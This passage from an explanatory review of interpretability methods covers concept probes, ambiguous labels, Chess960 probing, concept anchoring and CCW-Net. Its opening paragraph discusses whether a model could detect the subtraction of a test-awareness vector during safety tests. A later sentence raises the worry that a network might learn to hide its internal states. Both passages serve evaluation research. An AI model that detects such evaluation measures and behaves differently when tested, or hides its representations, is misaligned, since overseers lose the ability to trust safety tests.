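The commenter raises a different problem, that a model able to detect the subtraction would have a new reason to think it is being tested. Anthropic's results give this some support. At a suitable strength, subtracting a concept vector led Opus 4.1 to report an injection about as often as adding one did. But the researchers had told the model to expect injections in those trials. When they only asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 trials suggested real awareness of the injected concept. A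 safety test normally wouldn't ask even that, so detection was probably not a serious obstacle for models of that generation. It could become one for models that are better at it, and developers can check by asking the same detection questions while subtracting the test-awareness vector.

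## Is the concept that was found the one the user meant?

Most of the methods described so far take their concept from labelled examples, which may share more than one property. A vector for "this is a test" may instead represent an artificial tone that the test prompts share. If every picture of an airplane also shows the sky, a probe for airplanes may have found "sky", and removing its direction would then test whether the network uses the sky. Refitting the probe or deleting random directions for comparison would not expose the mistake, because neither check tests whether the labels isolate the intended concept.

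### Many concepts fit the same examples

Suppose a dataset contains 1,400 pictures and somebody labels 400 of them. If a concept is any way of sorting the pictures into two groups, then 2¹⁰⁰⁰ concepts fit the 400 labels. Almost all of them are arbitrary groupings that nobody would name and that a simple probe would be unlikely to learn. But "airplane" and "sky" may both fit, and both are easy to learn. More labels help tell them apart only if they cover pictures where the two differ, such as airplanes in hangars and skies without airplanes.

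*Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) describes this as a gap between a concept's extension, the set of things it applies to, and its meaning. The person who labels the pictures knows what "airplane" means, but the probe receives only part of the extension.

Network Dissection can also mislabel a unit because it matches units to a fixed list of labelled concepts, which may not include the right one. Räz borrows this argument from the philosopher van Fraassen, who pointed out that the best available explanation may only be the best of a bad lot. Having people name the concept themselves from the image regions that activate a unit doesn't settle the question, because the same region fits several descriptions. A unit that seems to detect airplanes might respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. This is a version of Quine's puzzle about reference.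 TCAV reduces the problem of the fixed list by letting users choose any examples they like, but the examples still don't determine which concept the user meant.

Räz proposes two partial remedies. The first is to look for the same concept with methods that can fail for different reasons. For example, feature visualisation constructs an artificial picture that activates a unit as strongly as possible, so it depends on an optimisation that TCAV doesn't need. If both methods find the concept of an airplane, that is better evidence than either result alone. The second is to use synthetic data with labels for intermediate concepts as well as the final classes.

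The two methods are not fully independent, because a person has to recognise the concept in both and may overlook the same thing twice. Combining them can still work. *Probing the Probes* (2025) studied background correlations because feature visualisation had shown how often probes depend on them. Synthetic data seems the stronger remedy, because whoever makes it decides which properties occur together. In the train pictures, the landscape behind each train is random, so it cannot indicate whether the train has a passenger car. But synthetic pictures help only if the network can process them sensibly.

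### Changing the background

For natural photographs, *Probing the Probes* recommends measuring accuracy separately on hard cases. A probe for horses that relies on pasture can still do well on typical pictures of horses, but it should do much worse on horses on a beach. Trained classifiers can learn to depend less on the background when their examples are diverse enough.

*On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) tested whether the background affects concept detection by pasting objects onto new backgrounds. It located concepts with Net2Vec in seven networks and measured how much the detected region overlapped the labelled one. Compared with arbitrary backgrounds, the overlap for airplanes was 11.3 percent higher in fields and 19.9 percent lower indoors. For bicycles, it was 10.9 percent higher in fields and 10.1 percent lower indoors. Both objects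 may be harder to pick out against clutter, which would explain these results more simply than an airplane concept that includes some open sky.

The choice of dataset can matter more than the background. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) ran Network Dissection on the same network with two sets of labelled pictures. Of the 123 neurons that responded strongly to a concept in both, 69 received very different labels. Only 7 of those 69 passed the usual threshold for both labels, which would suggest that they respond to several things. For the other 62, the label depended on which pictures the researchers used.

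Inserting a direction into a picture of an empty sky could help show whether the direction represents airplanes or sky. If it represents airplanes, the network should respond as if an airplane were there. If it represents sky, the insertion should change little, because the picture already contains sky.

### Labels that change the concept

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues studied eight image classifiers and accepted that the dataset gives the concept its meaning. Among several changes to the data, they trained probes on pictures the network had seen in its own training, which made no significant difference to the probes' accuracy, at least for the train and traffic-sign networks. Enlarging those networks raised probe accuracy by up to 1.8 percent on average, and shrinking them lowered it by up to 3.9 percent.

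Random errors in the labels did surprisingly little harm. Flipping 20 percent of the training labels reduced accuracy by 9.3 percent relative to its original value, and the loss became much worse only when more than 30 percent were flipped. Random errors mostly weaken the signal without pointing to any other concept.

Real labeling errors are often systematic. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues checked 11 attributes in a well-known dataset of bird photographs and found that 18.2 percent of the labels were wrong. In 93.4 percent of these cases, the attribute was labeled as present but wasn't visible. Since they had sampled equal numbers of positive and negative examples, about a third of the pictures labeled positive did not show the attribute. Probes that used the original labels did 13.1 percent worse, a larger drop than a similar amount of random noise caused.

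The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers also tested these probes on the original labels. If 18.2 percent of the test labels are wrong, even a perfect detector of visible attributes scores only about 82 percent. But some of the "wrong" labels may be correct for a different concept. When de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues relabelled the pictures, they marked a yellow belly as absent if the photograph hid it, even when the species is known for having one. "A yellow belly is visible" and "this bird has a yellow belly" are both reasonable concepts, but they differ enough that a probe for one detects the other poorly.

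A probe can score well on new pictures even if it has learned a different property that coincides with the concept the user meant. The test pictures normally come from the same source as the training pictures, so a property that coincides with the concept in one set will usually do so in the other.

### Chess without familiar openings

In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order, so players can't rely on memorised openings. The rules of movement and most strategic ideas stay the same. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) uses this variant to test whether probes for chess concepts still work in unfamiliar positions. The model studied is a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without searching through future moves, but plays Chess960 much worse.

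The standard positions came from an existing collection labelled by theme, and experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six concepts. One concept is the knight outpost, a protected square from which enemy pawns cannot easily drive a knight away. The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe that uses as few units as possible.

| Concept | Trained and tested on standard chess | Trained on standard chess, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
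|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 74.2% |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 68.7% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 74.6% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 76.5% |

Two other kinds of probe also did worse on Chess960. Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop as 10 to 20 percent, but across all three probes and six concepts it ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and averages 7.6. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract concepts.

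The drop would be expected if the probes had partly learned something other than the concepts. In standard games, knight outposts tend to arise from certain openings with characteristic pawn structures, which a probe trained on such games could have learned to recognise instead. But then a probe trained on Chess960 should do better on Chess960, and on average it did slightly worse (72.0 percent, compared with 73.9). Forty positions per concept may be too few, since accuracy in the image classifiers began to level off only at around 200 examples. The network may also represent all six concepts less clearly in positions that it plays badly. The results aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

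Accuracy also fell with depth, from 70 to 85 percent in the early layers to between 50 and 65 percent by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues take this to mean that the network's later representations become alien to people. But the early layers may still contain most of the information about the board, from which a probe can compute the concept, while the later layers keep only what helps to evaluate a move. Probing an untrained copy of the network, as researchers proposed for AlphaZero, would show how much of the early accuracy comes from the board alone. Lomasov and colleagues also made no interventions, so their results don't show whether the network uses any of these concepts to choose its moves.

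### Four tests for a concept

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick ask what a network's internal states must do to deserve the name "concept". They take their criteria from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that concepts apply to things in the world, combine into larger concepts, and act as causes. Their drawings belong to 18 made-up categories, each with one of three layouts, three shapes and two kinds of stroke. They tested five image networks, with a linear classifier on top to name the category:

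1. Is the concept grounded? Changing only the shape in a drawing should change the category's name accordingly. The networks named about 98 percent of such drawings correctly.
2. Is it the same concept in different contexts? A probe that learns layouts from smooth ovals should also recognise them in fuzzy rectangles. Accuracy on new combinations was about 75 percent after training on a single combination of shape and stroke, and higher after training on more.
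3. Is it separable? After the removal of layout, probes should no longer detect layout but should still detect shape and stroke. The networks largely passed.
4. Is it a cause? This is the earlier test with blicks and slups, which the classifier should only be able to guess between once layout is gone. All five networks failed.

The first two tests address the problem of ambiguous examples. A probe that had learned "horizontal ovals" instead of "horizontal" would fail on rectangles. Lovering and Pavlick also made colour a misleading clue by giving 99 percent of each category's training drawings the same colour. On drawings where colour no longer helped, the pretrained networks still labelled 75 percent correctly, compared with 5.6 percent by chance, so they had learned more than colour, although colour still affected them.

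The failure of the fourth test is not conclusive. Lovering and Pavlick used INLP to remove each concept but reported results after deleting only the first direction, and the classifier may have read layout along another. Deleting more directions also failed the test, because it made the networks worse at every concept, including those that should have stayed intact. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the representation or the removal caused the failure.

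They also suggest that the networks represent "horizontal oval" as its own unit, alongside "horizontal" and "oval", and that the classifier uses only the combination. They looked for signs that the networks build combinations from the parts. Across layers, categories became readable only after their parts did, and the overall error rates were similar. But until the final layer, the probes for the parts and the probes for the category mostly erred on different drawings. This too is inconclusive, because two probes performing at chance will make different mistakes even if they depend on the same information.

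LEACE, which appeared a year later, would make the fourth test far less damaging to other concepts. The removal would have to work within each combination of shape and stroke as well as overall.

### Reserving a place for the concept

If it is so hard to find a concept after training, one could decide beforehand where it should go. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, do this in a small network that compresses a colour's red, green and blue values into four or five numbers and then reconstructs the colour. The network scales each compressed vector *z* to length 1. Besides reconstruction errors, training penalises two things:

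- Crowding: for each pair of colours, the penalty is the cosine between their vectors raised to the power of 100. It is 0.37 for a cosine of 0.99 but only about 0.00003 for a cosine of 0.9, so it affects only vectors that almost coincide.
- Distance from the anchor: for examples labelled "red", the penalty is 1 − *z · v*, where *v* is the direction reserved for red. It is zero when the vector points exactly along *v*.

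About 83 labelled examples out of 96,064 were enough to place red on the first coordinate, with nearby colours around it. Fraser and Wielopolski then removed red in two ways. Suppression projects out the red direction while the network runs. Weight ablation permanently zeroes the weights that write to or read from the first coordinate. The table shows the increase in reconstruction error. For comparison, replacing pure red with medium grey would give 0.25, and replacing it with a random colour would give 0.33 on average.

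| Colour | Suppression | Weight ablation | Weight ablation with a reserved coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Weight ablation destroyed cyan because training had not prevented the network from representing cyan, red's opposite, with negative values on the same coordinate. Suppression seems to have acted only on the red side, since a full projection would have removed those negative values too. For the last column, Fraser and Wielopolski retrained the network with an extra penalty that pushes all colours off the first coordinate early in training, then lets the anchor pull red back, so that only red used that coordinate.

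For each design, these figures come from the most selective of the best models among 60 training runs. Fraser and Wielopolski measured selectivity as the *R*² of predicting the damage to a colour from its similarity to red. Suppression averaged 0.95, with a spread of 0.02 between runs. Weight ablation with a reserved coordinate averaged 0.86, with a spread of 0.15, so some of its runs gave much less selective deletions.

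*Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a less technical account, answers the objection that training on a network's internal states might teach it to hide them. The anchor penalises the network only for representing red in the wrong place. That reply is reasonable for the anchor, but the temporary penalty that clears the coordinate does push red away for a while. A harder problem is that the researchers have not tried the method on transformers, where a concept could bypass its reserved place through the residual stream or return through attention to earlier words. Concepts more complicated than a colour may also need more labels.

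Anchoring reserves a direction for a concept, but the labelled examples still define the concept. If every example of "airplane" also contained sky, training could move sky to the reserved direction too. This problem doesn't arise for colours, because three numbers specify a colour completely.

### Routing decisions through labelled concepts

In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) make a network's decisions pass through labelled concepts. Their system, CCW-Net, converts the last hidden layer of a trained network into one vector per concept. Each vector's length indicates whether the concept is present, and its direction can encode details, such as how sharp a left turn is. A new output stage takes only these vectors as input, and a vector of length zero contributes nothing to its output.

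Training also rewards three causal properties. Changing an absent concept's vector should not affect the output, the present concepts should be enough to produce the right output, and the separate contributions should add up to the total.

To test the result, Rountree and colleagues compare situations that differ in one label, such as an aircraft climbing or diving while it pursues another. They exchange the vectors of the concepts whose labels stay the same and record how much the output changes. If two present concepts have effects of 6 and 3, and two absent ones have effects of 0.5 each, the absent concepts account for 1/10 of the total effect. Ideally, their share would be zero. The bird labels don't allow such comparisons, so the researchers switch off each concept in turn. The table shows the absent concepts' share of the total effect.

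| System | Aircraft control | Car racing | Bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW-Net with causal training | 5.5% | 10.2% | not tested |
| CCW-Net without causal training | 11.9% | 12.5% | 8.7% |
| Earlier concept-based network | 50.0% | 66.9% | 58.4% |

The earlier networks also predicted the concepts with at least 90 percent accuracy, yet absent concepts carried half or more of the effect. Accurate concept labels therefore don't guarantee that the output depends on the right concepts. Most of the improvement comes from CCW-Net's design, which leaves absent concepts almost no way to affect the output. The causal training adds 6 points for aircraft and only 2 for cars, where the difference is within the uncertainty. Absent concepts also still carried about a quarter of the effect in turns, which the average for cars doesn't show.

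Whether a concept's absence should affect a prediction is debatable. A birdwatcher may rule out a cardinal because the bird has no crest, and an image classifier may recognise an Irish setter partly by the lack of a spaniel's snout. CCW-Net makes such reasoning difficult, which simplifies explanations but might exclude useful evidence.

Wrong labels did far more damage here than to ordinary probes. In one set of aircraft experiments, 10 percent label noise lowered the share carried by present concepts from 97.3 to 71.6 percent but hardly changed the accuracy of the predicted concepts, so checking only that accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Labelling only 10 percent of the data did much less harm, lowering the share to 93.3 percent.

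The bird experiment shows why even a concept with a large causal effect may not be the intended one. Its 112 attribute labels belong to species, not to individual photographs, so a network that recognises the species could fill in all the attributes, including those that the photograph hides. Its "yellow belly" vector might then mean "one of the species with yellow bellies". In that case, the explanation "I chose this species because of its yellow belly" would be wrong, because the network would have inferred the yellow belly from the species. CCW-Net predicted the attributes with 99.6 percent accuracy, which is consistent with this possibility but doesn't establish it.

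### The cost of choosing in advance

Both approaches require somebody to choose the concepts before training. Sharkey and colleagues point out that probes can also find only concepts that people have defined precisely enough to label. But a new probe takes minutes to train, while adding a forgotten concept to an anchored network may mean retraining the whole network. When Rountree and colleagues left one concept out of the aircraft labels, the share carried by present concepts fell to between 79.9 and 94.6 percent, depending on which concept was left out.

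Neither approach explains a network that already exists. Anchoring has to shape the activations as they form. CCW-Net can use an existing network's last hidden layer, but it replaces the output stage, so its measurements describe the decisions of the new stage. The original network may have used the same hidden layer in a completely different way. In the racing task, CCW-Net's squared error was 0.042, compared with 0.0015 for the earlier concept-based network, although both could drive around the track.
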